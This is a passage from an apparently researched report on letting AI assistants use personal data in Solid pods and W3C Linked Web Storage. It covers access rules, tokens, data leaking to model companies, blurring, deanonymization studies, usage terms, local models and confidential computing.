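The app's next step depends on the version of the specification. In the Solid Community Group's *Solid-OIDC* (2022), the app takes the token to an authorization server, which issues a separate access token for Bob's pod. The Solid Community Group's *Solid-OIDC* (2026) describes the simpler method that existing Solid software uses, in which the login service issues one access token for every pod. The sample token in the 2026 version is valid for a year, though this is only an example, and the secret key limits the damage if a token is stolen. The group warns that if a login service adds extra information about the user to such a token, pods that don't need that information could receive it.

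### Rules about who may read a file

Solid has two languages for permissions, Web Access Control (WAC) and Access Control Policy (ACP).

A WAC rule names a file or folder, the people or software that may use it, and what they may do. The options are read, write, append (add without removing anything) and control, which means changing the rules themselves. In an example from W3C, anyone may read a contact card, but only its owner may change it. A rule that lets an assistant read Ines's restaurant visits from 2025 could look like this:

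```
<#restaurants>
    a acl:Authorization ;
    acl:agent ex:assistant ;
    acl:accessTo </dining/2025/> ;
    acl:default </dining/2025/> ;
    acl:mode acl:Read .
```

The `agent` line identifies the assistant by its own WebID, which is shortened here. The `accessTo` line covers the folder, and the `default` line covers the files inside it.

A pod is closed by default, contrary to what Fenwick and colleagues claim. In the Solid Community Group's *Web Access Control* (2022), rules can only permit access, and the server refuses any request that no rule permits. ACP also grants access only where a rule allows it. Ines therefore doesn't need a rule to keep the assistant out of her health folder, although a host could still set up new pods with generous rules.

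Under WAC, a file inherits its folder's rules only if it has none of its own. If Ines gives one file a rule that lets Marta read it, the assistant loses access to that file unless Ines also repeats the assistant's rule there.

In the Solid Community Group's *Access Control Policy (ACP)*, by contrast, rules on a folder can apply to everything below it, in addition to each file's own rules. ACP rules can also forbid access, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. Ines could forbid the assistant to read anything in `/health/`, and a permission added to one file there by mistake would have no effect. The rules can name an app or a login service as well as a person.

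Naming the app matters for an AI assistant. In Morgan and colleagues' example, Alice's login gives Decent Photos the tokens to reach anything she can reach, in any pod. If Ines logged in to an assistant this way, its requests would count as hers. As the pod's owner, she automatically has control over everything in it, including `/health/`, so the assistant would too. She could avoid this by giving the assistant its own WebID, as in the rule above, or by limiting what each app may do on her behalf.

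ACP supports such limits. The 2022 version of WAC can tell web apps apart only by the website a browser request comes from. Carvalho (2026), a Solid developer, has proposed WAC rules that name the app or the login service. Under the proposal, a server that didn't support such a condition would ignore the whole permission, because ignoring only the condition would open a file meant for one app to all of them.

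Even with such rules, a server has to identify the app requesting access. The Solid Community Group considers this difficult, because most apps can't keep a credential secret and registration is optional. The two languages also make more work for developers, because a server may support just one and the Solid Protocol therefore requires apps to support both.

### One request, step by step

W3C is developing Linked Web Storage (LWS), a standard based on Solid's ideas. The request below follows the LWS drafts, mainly *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (2026).

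Suppose that in December 2026 an assistant wants to suggest a restaurant for Ines's birthday. It sends her pod an access request to read files in `/dining/2025/` and add new ones. Ines lets it read but not add anything, and the pod saves this grant:

| Part of the grant | Value |
|---|---|
| Who | The assistant, under its own identity |
| Action | Read |
| Where | `/dining/2025/` |
| Purpose | Restaurant suggestions |
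| Ends | 31 December 2026 |

The grant records Ines's decision, but the assistant can't get access just by presenting it. The server has to turn the grant into access rules, perhaps like the WAC rule above. It also has to enforce the purpose and the end date, which that rule can't express. The server can easily check the date, but for the purpose it can only compare what the assistant states with what Ines allowed. Restricting what the assistant does with the visits afterwards would require usage control.

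The assistant can now fetch the file:

1. It tries to read `/dining/2025/visits.ttl` without a token. The server answers with code 401, "Unauthorized", and the address of the authorization server that issues tokens for this pod.
2. It gets a signed credential from its login service to prove its identity. The sample credential that Coburn gives in *LWS 1.0 Authentication Suite* (2026) is valid for five minutes.
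3. It sends the credential to the authorization server, along with the address of Ines's pod. The authorization server fetches the assistant's identity document, checks that it lists this login service, and verifies the signature.
4. The authorization server returns an access token that identifies the assistant, its app and the pod. In its first draft, W3C recommends a lifetime of five minutes or less, though its sample reply shows an hour.
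5. The assistant repeats its request, this time with the token:

```
GET /dining/2025/visits.ttl HTTP/1.1
Host: ines.example
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN
Accept: text/turtle
```

The server checks that the signature is genuine, that the token is for this pod and that the token hasn't expired. It then checks the access rules, finds that the assistant may read this folder, and returns the file with status code 200 ("OK").

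If the assistant now requests `/health/sleep-2025.ttl`, its token is still valid because it covers the whole pod. But no rule allows the assistant to read that file, so the server returns 403, "Forbidden". The server can instead return 404, "Not Found", to avoid revealing whether the file exists.

In January the assistant would lose access anyway, but Ines changes her mind a week after her birthday. Her pod app sends a DELETE request for the grant, and the server has to adjust its rules:

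| What the assistant tries | While the grant exists | After Ines deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the restaurant visits | 200, with the file | 403 or 404 |
| Read the sleep data | 403 or 404 | 403 or 404 |
| Receive notices of changes to the dining folder | Allowed, if it subscribed | The server stops sending them |

An unexpired token alone doesn't give the assistant access, because it proves only who is calling, and the server still has to check the access rules. W3C lets each server decide how to update those rules after a deletion and sets no deadline.

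Servers don't have to offer access grants, and for those that do, W3C only recommends support for deleting them. On some servers, Ines might have to use the host's own settings page to revoke access, and a permissions app from another company might not work. If she had also made the dining folder public, the assistant could still read it after she deleted the grant. The assistant may also already have a copy of the visits, which the pod cannot delete.

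### How Linked Web Storage differs from Solid

W3C published the first public draft of LWS on 31 March 2026 and a newer one on 23 November. LWS is on track to become a W3C standard, unlike Solid's own specifications, which come from a community group. LWS draws heavily on the Solid Protocol, which Berners-Lee helped to edit.

An LWS server has two parts, the storage and the authorization server, which can run on the same machine or on different ones. Each storage has a description, a short document that apps can read to find the address of its top folder and the optional features the pod supports, such as notifications or access requests.

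W3C's LWS draft defines four operations: create, read, update and delete. Each must either succeed completely or change nothing. The draft also lets apps that share a file avoid overwriting each other's changes. Suppose Ines's calendar app and her restaurant app both open `visits.ttl`, and each adds a dinner. Without a check, the second app to save would erase the first one's entry. To prevent this, the server labels each version of a file, and an app can send the label of the version it read along with its update. If the file has changed since then, the server rejects the update with code 412, and the app has to fetch the new version before trying again.

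W3C's *First Public Working Drafts for the Linked Web Storage (LWS) 1.0 Authentication* announces four options for identity. They include OpenID Connect; SAML 2.0, which many companies and universities use for staff logins; and self-signed identities, which let a person or program sign with its own key instead of relying on a login company. An LWS server looks up a short identity document rather than a WebID profile.

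More choice of identity may not help Ines if her pod's host rejects the kind she picks, since LWS servers don't have to accept every kind. Some Solid products already limit the choice. In a standard installation of Inrupt's server, for example, business customers connect it to their own login system. They need a Solid login service only if the server has to work with other Solid servers.

A single identity also makes people easier to track. Coburn, who works at Inrupt, points out that servers can use a permanent identifier to link someone's activity across visits and files. The company that hosts the identity document can also see which servers look it up, and when. Servers can reveal less to that company by keeping a copy of the document.

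The main technical differences are:

| | Solid | LWS |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | WebID | A choice of OpenID Connect, SAML 2.0 or self-signed identities |
| File addresses | Include the folder | Need not include the folder, because separate links show it |
| Address of a new file | The app or the server chooses it | The server chooses it |
| Permissions | WAC, ACP or both | The server's own rules, with optional standard requests and grants |
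| Changing part of a file | Commands for linked data | Commands for JSON, a common data format |
| Access tokens | One for all pods in the 2026 version | One for each storage |
| Protection of a stolen token | A secret key | A short lifetime |

In Solid, moving `visits.ttl` to another folder changes its address, and any link to the old address may break. An LWS server can keep the address the same, which is useful when people reorganise their files.

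LWS is still a draft, so developers who build on it now will have to keep up with changes. Between March and November, W3C changed how an app finds a storage's description and the format of that description, so an app written for the March draft could fail on a server that follows the November one. W3C also moved the rules for tokens into a separate document. The token steps in Ines's example follow the March draft.

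The November draft does not yet specify features to help people change storage providers. Its section on them contains only a sentence on what it should cover and a note that W3C left it blank on purpose. Ines could still have an app copy every file to a new host. But the new server would choose new addresses, so links between her files could break, and she would have to set up her permissions again.

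### The host can read the files

The access rules protect Ines's data from apps and other people, but not necessarily from the company that runs the pod. The Solid Protocol recommends encrypting data sent to and from the server to stop eavesdroppers, but it doesn't require servers to store files in a form the host can't read. W3C also discusses encryption only for data in transit.

Some of Solid's features require the host to be able to read files. For example, an app can tell the server to replace one statement in a linked-data file, but the server couldn't find that statement if the file were encrypted. The server also has to convert linked data between two formats, depending on which one an app prefers.

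Ines's apps could encrypt files before uploading them, so the host would see only details such as addresses, sizes and times of access. But every app that used a file would need the key, and the server could no longer edit or convert the contents. Pods that store readable files may still be a reasonable choice for someone who trusts the host more than an assistant's maker. However, the user must trust the host to some degree, and a thief who broke into the server could read the files despite Ines's access rules.

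### Permissions cover whole files

An assistant may only need to know that Ines likes Thai food and quiet rooms to suggest a birthday restaurant. But the file it can read, `visits.ttl`, lists every place she visited and when, and perhaps who was with her. *Access Control*, a guide to Solid's permissions, explains that WAC rules apply to resources "instead of triples", meaning whole files rather than the individual statements in them. LWS grants can also be limited by a file's format or type, such as playlists and songs, but they still cover the whole of each matching file.

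Suppose one of last year's visits was a dinner with a recruiter. To hide that entry while sharing the rest of the file, Ines would have to move it into a separate file with stricter access rules. She could do this for every episode in her lifelog, but the dense lifelogs in TimelineQA had about 79,000 episodes each, far too many to sort by hand. Folders help only with data that fits neatly into one of them, and a dinner straight after a clinic appointment could belong under both dining and health.

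A practical alternative is to have a trusted app write a small file of Ines's favourite cuisines and preferences, and share only that file. This works well for questions she can predict, but less well for an assistant that should answer anything, and the file would need updating as her tastes changed.

People can also share a file by accident, because its permissions often depend on its folder. W3C notes that moving a file may change who can read it, even if nobody edits a rule. Ines keeps a food diary for her doctor in `/health/`. If she or an app moved it to `/dining/2025/`, the assistant could read it. W3C lets developers decide whether and how to warn her.

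A folder listing can reveal information about a file that the assistant can't open. When an app lists the contents of a folder, an LWS server must include every file the app is allowed to read, and it may also include files the app isn't allowed to read. Suppose Ines puts the recruiter dinner in `/dining/2025/dinner-with-recruiter.ttl` and blocks the assistant from it. If the assistant requested that file directly, the server could answer 404 and conceal that it exists. But the folder listing could still show the file's name, which is enough to reveal the dinner Ines wanted to hide, along with the file's format and probably its size and the date of the last change.

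A careful host would leave such files out of the listing, which W3C's rules allow. The server could also choose a meaningless address, such as `f8c3de3d`, that wouldn't reveal the recruiter, but the assistant might still learn that the folder contains a file Ines chose not to share.

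## Can an assistant use a pod without passing the data on?

A pod's access rules apply until the server sends a file. After that the assistant has a copy, and most assistants can't do much with it alone. To suggest a restaurant, the assistant sends Ines's visits in a prompt to a model that runs on another company's computers. Ines gave permission only to the assistant, but the model's owner now has the visits too, and her pod doesn't record that second transfer. Revoking access would not remove either copy.

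*Decentralized Generative AI Framework with Solid*, by Adi, Anggita and Kurniawan, describes a prototype chat app, DIKE-Chat, that checks permissions with the user's pod, copies the data into a cache and gives it to a model as background for its answers. The app then saves the conversation in the pod. Users can switch between ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and other models and continue the same conversation. This is an advantage over leaving their history with one company, but each switch can give another company a copy of their data.

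The researchers rate DIKE-Chat above ordinary chatbots for privacy, but they didn't test whether it leaks data. They asked it five questions about public transport, such as what its benefits and challenges are in modern cities, and its answers averaged 4.8 out of 5 for relevance. A model could answer those questions well without knowing anything about the user.

### Charlie

In *Charlie works for Bob*, Berners-Lee (2017) imagined a man who was fed up with Alexa and Siri because they seemed to work for other people. Bob gets his own assistant, Charlie, and gives it all his financial, health and social data. Charlie dismisses some offers for Bob's art, plans a dinner for vegan relatives and tells him it has just invested a little in a start-up. When Bob asks who it works for, it answers, "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob." Because Bob trusts Charlie, he shares more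 data, which makes Charlie more useful and increases his trust. Berners-Lee didn't say whose computers Charlie would run on.

After ChatGPT appeared, Fortune (2023) reported Tim Berners-Lee's suggestion that a similar chatbot could use pods to act as a personal assistant. John Bruce, who runs Inrupt, wrote in *Why Agentic Wallets™?* (2025) that the company had expected to wait twenty years for Charlie, its envisioned AI assistant, but that language models had made it possible a decade early. Bruce announced a product called Agentic Wallets, which lets users choose what data an AI may see and for which uses.

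Inrupt presented Charlie at two technology festivals in the summer of 2026. It now sits between the user's store and other companies' models, so an assistant that works for Bob sends his questions to models that don't work for him. According to Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026), Charlie first selects the data relevant to a request, then removes details that identify the user, and finally alters the rest while keeping it close enough to the truth for a useful answer. For Ines's birthday, it might select last year's restaurant visits, remove her name and Marta's, and change "Baan Thai, 16 May, €31.40" to "a Thai place, in spring, about €30".

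Berners-Lee said in an interview, published as New Vision's *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026), that the outside model "gets a picture" but can't really use it to identify the person. Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie “the most interesting thing in tech”* (2026) quotes Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, who was delighted by the idea of feeding "false data" to a model for protection. He described the trade-off as whether slightly wrong data can produce an equally good answer with a little more privacy.

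In these announcements, Inrupt doesn't explain how Charlie decides what to change or by how much, or give any test results. Its product page, *Meet Charlie*, shows the disguise in a screenshot of real details next to altered ones. In June 2026 Charlie was not yet available, and Inrupt was inviting people to sign up as early testers. In the Solid forum thread *Maintaining LLM conversations in Solid*, one member had heard that a working version existed but hadn't seen how it worked. The same member doubted that Inrupt's wallets were really Solid, though Inrupt says they are built on the Solid protocol.

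It is also unclear who sees the data before Charlie alters it. According to SXSW London's *Meet Charlie* (2026), the programme entry for the June demonstration, Charlie shows users exactly what it will send before the data leaves their device. Inrupt says the store stays with a trusted organisation, such as a bank or telecom company, and that Inrupt can't see the contents. Both could be accurate, but a bank that runs both the store and the software may be able to read all the original data.

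The user's account with the model company could reveal who they are, even if Charlie removes identifying details from the prompt. SXSW London describes Charlie as standing in front of the AI tools people already use. If Ines logs in to her own ChatGPT account, with her email address and bank card on file, OpenAI knows who is asking. To hide her identity, Charlie would have to send requests through an account that many customers share. Inrupt hasn't said in its announcements whether Charlie does this.

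### What remains after the names are gone

Even if Charlie does use a shared account and removes every name, address and phone number, the remaining places and times can still single Ines out. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people. The records had no names, only the hour and the nearest antenna. Four of a person's records, chosen at random, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the times and places less exact reduced this share only slowly.

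Once someone's record has been singled out, it still has to be linked to their name. To find Ines in such a dataset, someone would need to know from another source where she was on about four occasions. Her restaurant reviews, tagged photos or card payments could reveal this, and a year of restaurant visits includes far more than four occasions.

Language models make the matching easier because they can work with ordinary prose instead of tables. Anthropic published interviews with scientists about their use of AI, without the scientists' names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of the 24 interviews to particular scientific works, and so to their authors.

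Lermen, Paleka and colleagues automated the process for larger groups in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their software used models to extract clues from anonymous accounts, search for similar profiles and compare the best candidates. In the most successful test, it found 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. Nine in ten of the software's matches were correct.

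These experiments used fairly long samples of people's writing or speech, and a single short prompt about Thai food reveals much less. A model company may also have no reason to identify Ines. But it may keep her prompts for years, and a thief could try to identify her from them.

### What blurring costs

Blurring replaces an exact detail with a vaguer or slightly false one. Suppose Ines wants to eat within 500 metres of where she is, in a city with 2,000 residents and ten restaurants per square kilometre. Her assistant sends the model a circle that contains her position. To be sure of including every restaurant near her, the model has to consider all those within 500 metres of any point in the circle:

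| What the assistant sends | Residents in the area | Restaurants to consider | Share within 500 m of Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | One building | 8 | 100% |
| Circle, 100 m radius | 63 | 11 | 69% |
| Circle, 1 km radius | 6,300 | 71 | 11% |
| Circle, 5 km radius | 157,000 | 950 | Under 1% |

With the one-kilometre circle, Ines is one of 6,300 residents, but only one suggestion in nine is close enough. Her own software can fix most of this problem by requesting all 71 restaurants and using her exact position to pick the eight nearby, so the model never receives her exact position. The answer takes longer, and her software has to be good enough to choose.

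Random changes also protect her less as she makes more requests from the same place. If the assistant shifted her position by about a kilometre in a new random direction each time, someone with 100 requests from the same flat could average them and get within roughly 100 metres. The assistant could reuse one false position instead, but then anyone could use it to link her requests.

A date of birth combined with a place quickly narrows down who someone could be. If the ages of the 6,300 people in the circle are spread evenly over 80 years, about 790 of them were born in the same decade as Ines, 79 in the same year and seven in the same month. Usually, only Ines would have her full date of birth. The model needs no more than the decade to recommend a restaurant, so blurring the date doesn't make the recommendation worse. If she asks when she can claim a pension, it needs at least the month.

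The same goes for the dates of events. Moving last year's dinners by a week doesn't affect a question about what Ines likes to eat. But if Nora asks what is open on the night of her hotel stay, or whether enough hours have passed since her last painkiller, a changed time produces a wrong answer that looks right. Allergies, doses and deadlines must be sent unchanged or not sent at all. So Charlie would need to know which details matter for every request, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question.

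### Puda

*Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) lets the user decide how much detail to share. The system, built by researchers at SoftBank and several smaller Japanese organisations, records the web pages a person visits and prepares three versions of that record. The most detailed lists each page's address and title with a summary. The second contains only keywords, which can still include a place name or an illness. The least detailed contains only categories from a fixed list of up to 810.

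If Ines had read the menu of Baan Thai, the versions might be the page itself, "Thai food, Ghent" and "restaurants". A model that picks from the fixed list can choose the wrong category, but it can't reveal a name that isn't on the list. The categories may still be sensitive if they include illnesses, and an unusual set of them could set one person apart from others.

For the test, eight people played 20 invented characters, such as an 18-year-old K-pop fan in Chiba, and browsed the web as each of them for about an hour and a half. A travel agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then proposed trips. The same model scored the trips from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the character's tastes, how fresh the ideas were and how well the agent justified them:

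| What the travel agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Profile only | 3.30 |
| Profile and broad categories (26 in the list) | 3.73 |
| Profile and detailed categories (810 in the list) | 4.20 |
| Profile and best set of keywords | 4.27 |
| Profile and full browsing history | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues emphasise that detailed categories achieved 97.2% of the score for the full history. That comparison overstates the value of the categories, because an agent with no data scored 53%. It is fairer to measure how much the categories add to the profile. The full history raised the score by 1.02 points and the categories raised it by 0.90, about 88% as much. This is still a good result, and it suggests that an assistant planning a holiday has little need for a list of every page its user has read.

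The scores are only rough evidence. When eight people rated a sample of the trips, their average ratings agreed only moderately with the model's. Travel ideas are also an easy test, because a person who likes hot springs will enjoy many different towns, whereas an assistant asked to rebook a particular hotel would need to know which one.

The experiment shows very little about privacy. The travel agent received the character's profile, which contained their name, address, gender, age and date of birth, along with every version of the history. The researchers included these details because people usually give them when they open an account. The categories limited what the agent learned about each character's interests but did not hide who the character was, and nobody tried to identify anyone from the categories alone. To create the categories, the team also sent the detailed history to GPT-5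 nano, a cloud model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for future models that could do this on a user's own machine. The team designed the system that would check permissions but did not build it.

### Passing on answers instead of records

An assistant can sometimes send a question to where the data is held instead of moving the data. Bonatti and colleagues imagine Sam, who is cooking for his friend Jane. Sam's agent sends a list of possible recipes to Jane's agent, which advises against the ones with coriander because Jane hates it. Sam's agent doesn't need Jane's food diary. But the answer does reveal one of her dislikes, and someone who asked about enough recipes could reconstruct much of her diet.

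They also expect such agents to warn their users before sharing something risky. For example, a supermarket that learned about a customer's severe allergy could sell that information, and the customer's life insurance might become more expensive. Their paper is a proposal with a road map, not an experiment. Its list of unsolved problems includes how to control what others do with the data and who is liable when an agent does something wrong.

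*Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, a 2026 workshop paper by Spadea, Carta and colleagues, describes the engineering in more detail. In its design, a model on the user's device requests individual statements relevant to the task from the pod, such as income but not health. This would give finer control than Solid's permissions, which apply to whole files. When agents deal with each other, the outside agent receives only the outcome. If Ines's agent moved a meeting because of a medical appointment, her colleague's agent would receive the new time but not the reason.

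The design also lets many people improve a shared model without pooling their records. Each device trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. Before sending them, the device limits the size of the changes and adds random noise, so that nobody can easily work out a person's data from them.

The accuracy results are promising. Using an American survey of household finances, the researchers trained a model in this distributed way to predict who would get into financial trouble. It scored 42.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, almost the same as the 42.4% for a model trained on all the data in one place. Models trained on a single state's data averaged 33.3%. But the researchers ran the tests before fully connecting the system to Solid, and the paper doesn't report how much noise they used. The amount matters because very little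 noise would make accuracy easy to keep but would protect privacy only weakly.

### Attaching terms to the data

If Ines's data does have to leave the pod in readable form, she can attach conditions to it. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, expresses such conditions in a form that software can process. An ODRL policy contains permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each one can name the parties, the data, the action and any limits. Part of an agreement between Ines and the company behind her assistant might look like this:

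```
<#agreement-7>
    a odrl:Agreement ;
    odrl:permission [
        odrl:assigner ex:ines ;
        odrl:assignee ex:assistant-company ;
        odrl:target </dining/2025/visits.ttl> ;
        odrl:action odrl:read ;
        odrl:constraint [
            odrl:leftOperand odrl:purpose ;
            odrl:operator odrl:eq ;
            odrl:rightOperand ex:restaurant-suggestions ] ] ;
    odrl:prohibition [
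        odrl:assigner ex:ines ;
        odrl:assignee ex:assistant-company ;
        odrl:target </dining/2025/visits.ttl> ;
        odrl:action odrl:distribute ] .
```

The company may read the file to suggest restaurants but may not pass it on. The agreement could also require the company to delete the data by 31 December. These terms are usage control, whereas the rules in Ines's pod that let the assistant open the file are access control. Spadea and colleagues would store such terms next to the data, so that any agent that reads the file also receives the terms.

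A company that wants to comply can have its software check the agreement before each use. If an employee tried to put the visits into a marketing database, the software could block the transfer because marketing is not the permitted purpose. But nothing forces the company to run that check, and a copy of the file is just as usable without the agreement.

Assistants also make the terms harder to write. If the company behind Ines's assistant sends data about her visits to a model owned by another company, it could break the ban on distribution the first time the assistant answers her. The agreement would need to allow that transfer and bind the model's owner to the same terms, including the deletion date. Ines would then have to rely on a company she may never have dealt with to keep to those terms.

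In the July 2026 webinar replies published by the EDM Association, a panel of Solid's supporters wrote that there is "no technical prevention of copying". One questioner asked how anyone could stop a company from passing data to its "6743 Advertisement Partners". The panel answered that no technology can guarantee this, but that Solid would make the terms explicit. Today people accept long conditions that often allow such sharing. With a pod they could agree to one purpose, and a company that went beyond it would be breaking a clear agreement. Berners-Lee (2023), in *Inference from Private Data*, similarly expected law and policy to provide protection that the design of a data system can't.

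In a dispute, Ines could use clear terms and a good log to prove that the company's assistant read her visits on 3 December and that the company had agreed to delete them by the end of the month. The log could not show what happened on the company's servers afterwards. If an advertiser seemed to know in March that she liked Thai food, the information could have come from her bank, her searches or the restaurant.

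Blurring could help with this problem. If the assistant gave each company a different false detail, such as a restaurant Ines had never visited, and that detail turned up elsewhere, she would have a good idea of who had leaked it. This works only for data that reappears in a recognisable form. A company that used her visits to train a model or set a price might leave no visible trace.

### Large and small companies

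A company tempted to misuse data has to weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught. If misuse earns €2 a year for each customer, a company with a million customers gains €2 million. If it has a one in 20 chance of being caught and punished, the penalty would have to exceed €40 million to make misuse unprofitable on average. A single customer who had lost €200 would be unlikely to go to court, however strong the evidence in the log. Evidence trails are therefore most useful to a regulator or a large group of customers, who could use thousands of matching logs to show that a breach was systematic.

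A large company has a reputation to protect, assets that a court can reach, and staff who might report wrongdoing. But it can also refuse Ines's terms. If Google offered its own agreement with a broad purpose such as "improving our services", she could accept it or do without Gemini. ODRL would record those terms as accurately as ones that protected her, and Google could then use her data widely without breaking any promise.

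A small company is more likely to accept Ines's conditions because it needs customers. With 1,000 customers, it would earn only €2,000 a year from the same misuse, so a penalty of just over €40,000 should deter it. But it might not have €40,000. It could also close, or sell its data to a buyer abroad, before anyone noticed. If it had closed, there would be no company left to penalise, even if Ines had excellent evidence.

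Pod hosts could do more about small companies than she could. The Solid panel describes both hosts that let in only approved apps and plans for certificates that would show which apps people can rely on. If a host removed an app from its list, the app would lose all of that host's customers at once, which would hurt a small developer far more than one complaint. The threat would be weak against ChatGPT or Gemini, because a host that blocked them might lose its own customers first.

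## Can a record be processed where no company can read it?

Penalties and certificates matter less if no company gets a readable copy of the record. Ines could run the model on her own computer, or on a company's computers if their hardware prevents the company from reading the data while it is processed.

### Running the model at home

OpenClaw is a popular AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, reads files there and takes instructions through messaging apps. Some Solid users have proposed connecting it to pods, so that it would log in and fetch only the files it needed for a task. But *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenClaw and similar agents send nearly every query to a model in the cloud. If OpenClaw read Ines's restaurant visits from her pod, the company running the model would normally get them too.

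Simply replacing a cloud model with one that runs at home works badly. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw scored 96.0% on PinchBench, a set of 23 tasks such as handling email and calendars. With Qwen3.5-9B, an open model of nine billion parameters, it scored 62.3%. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, the score fell from 58.0% to 19.2%. Much of the drop came from OpenClaw's prompts, tool descriptions and memory settings, which its developers had written for a cloud model.

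The researchers' own system, OpenJarvis, splits an assistant into four parts that users can change separately: the model, the program that runs it, the agent's instructions, and its tools and memory. A fifth part adjusts the other four. With the same small model, OpenJarvis scored 88.4% on PinchBench and 41.5% on GAIA.

To improve these scores further, a cloud model reads records of failed attempts and looks for patterns, such as a small model that never opens the calendar when a question depends on it. It then proposes changes, such as a clearer description of the calendar tool or more training for the small model. OpenJarvis tries each change on separate test tasks and keeps it only if the kind of failure it targets becomes rarer and no other kind gets worse by more than one percentage point. The process raised the small model's average over eight tests from 67.4% to 82.3%, for about $16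 per test in cloud fees.

The cloud model may receive some personal data during this tuning, but not afterwards. Users choose which records to share with it, and a scanner first removes personal details. Users who want to send nothing can have a larger local model propose the changes, but the main experiments did not test how well that works.

OpenJarvis could build much of Ines's lifelog on her own machine, because it has connectors to more than 25 sources, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Apple Health, iMessage, Spotify and Strava. Some data still leaves the machine when the assistant uses the web. OpenJarvis scans outgoing queries for personal details, but if Nora wants a restaurant near the Mayo Clinic, the search has to mention the clinic.

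### What local models still do worse

For each test, the table compares the best of three cloud models with two local models. The large local model, Qwen3.5-122B, was not tuned in the way described above.

| Task | Best cloud model | Large local model | Small local model after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and similar tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing and using tools | 53% | 60% | 63% |
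| Airline and shop customer service | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Programming | 94% | 79% | 83% |
| Telecom troubleshooting | 100% | 86% | 91% |
| Web questions with several steps | 62% | 55% | 47% |
| Web research for everyday and work questions | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Expert-level research reports | 96% | 81% | 93% |

On this evidence, a local model is good enough for routine errands. Larger cloud models still do better at web questions that need several steps, guiding someone through a technical repair, and research. Performance on programming depends on which local model the user picks. Gemma4-26B scored 99% on programming, more than any cloud model, but only 28% on using tools.

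None of these tests uses years of someone's own records, so they don't show how well OpenJarvis would answer questions about a lifelog. Newer open and cloud models have also come out since the tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that open models trail the best cloud models by six to twelve months on personal tasks.

They also report that local models cost about 800 times less per query, but this includes only fees, not hardware. Claude cost about 0.9 cents a query, and the large local model ran on a $3,499 Mac Studio. For that price, Ines could send Claude 100 queries a day for more than ten years. A heavy user who spends thousands of dollars a year on a cloud assistant would recover the price of the computer much sooner.

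Electricity adds little to the cost. A long query, with 32,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output, took the Mac Studio about a minute and a half and used three watt-hours, which cost roughly a tenth of a cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A $999 Mac Mini needed almost nine minutes with the small model and used two and a half times as much energy. The researchers say cloud models use far more energy per token, but they measured only the local machines and estimated cloud energy use from data-centre figures.

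### How an enclave works

People who can't or don't want to run their own computer could use confidential computing instead. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's operator should not be able to read. A confidential virtual machine extends this protection to a whole simulated computer.

Suppose Nora asks about restaurants near her hotel through an assistant that works this way:

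1. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The company's staff can switch the machine off, but they see only scrambled data.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code in the enclave and signs it. This signed proof is called attestation.
3. Nora's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. In Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone checks a ledger run by a third party, which makes it harder for Meta to slip one user a special version.
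4. If everything matches, the phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key that the company doesn't have. The phone uses it to encrypt the question.
5. The enclave decrypts the question, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

A temporary key is enough for one question, but a lifelog has to stay on a disk for years. The All Systems Go! conference talk *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) proposes a way to protect it. When the virtual machine first starts, it encrypts its disk and saves the key with a separate key service. At every later start, the service checks the machine's fingerprint before returning the key. If someone added a line of code that copied Nora's emails, the fingerprint would change and the service would not return the key. But if the assistant's maker also ran the key service, it could approve the altered version.

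A company can ignore the ODRL terms in Ines's pod, but attestation is harder to get around. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes how a guarantee about the code also limits what the data can be used for, because nobody can run other software on the data in the enclave. However, the proof only identifies the code, so if the approved code chose advertisements, the enclave would protect that too.

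### Apple, Google and Meta

The main commercial designs differ in where they keep a person's data between requests, as Kaviani and colleagues explain in their paper on Opal. Apple's Private Cloud Compute keeps the data on the user's device, which sends the relevant parts with each request. This leaves little on Apple's servers to steal, but a long record can outgrow a phone, and people want the same memory on all their devices. Google has announced an encrypted memory for Private AI Compute that stays on Google's servers, and an enclave decrypts it for each request.

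Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. On 13 May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which lets WhatsApp users talk to Meta AI without Meta being able to read the conversation. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) calls this the most significant structural step in consumer chatbot privacy in two years, because the system's architecture protects the conversation, rather than a contract. Google added its October exception for ads by editing a policy, whereas Meta would have to change the code or the hardware to start reading private chats, and new code would have a new fingerprint.

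| System | Where the user's data stays | Can the company read it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | User's device | No, by design | In use |
| Google Private AI Compute, with memory | Google's encrypted storage | No, by design | Memory announced |
| Meta Private Processing | Mostly the user's phone | No, by design | In use |
| Muse Secure VM | Meta's servers | Nothing in the design prevents it | In use |
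| Muse Confidential VM | Meta's servers, with a key only the user holds | No, by design | Promised for 2026 |

### Muse's two machines

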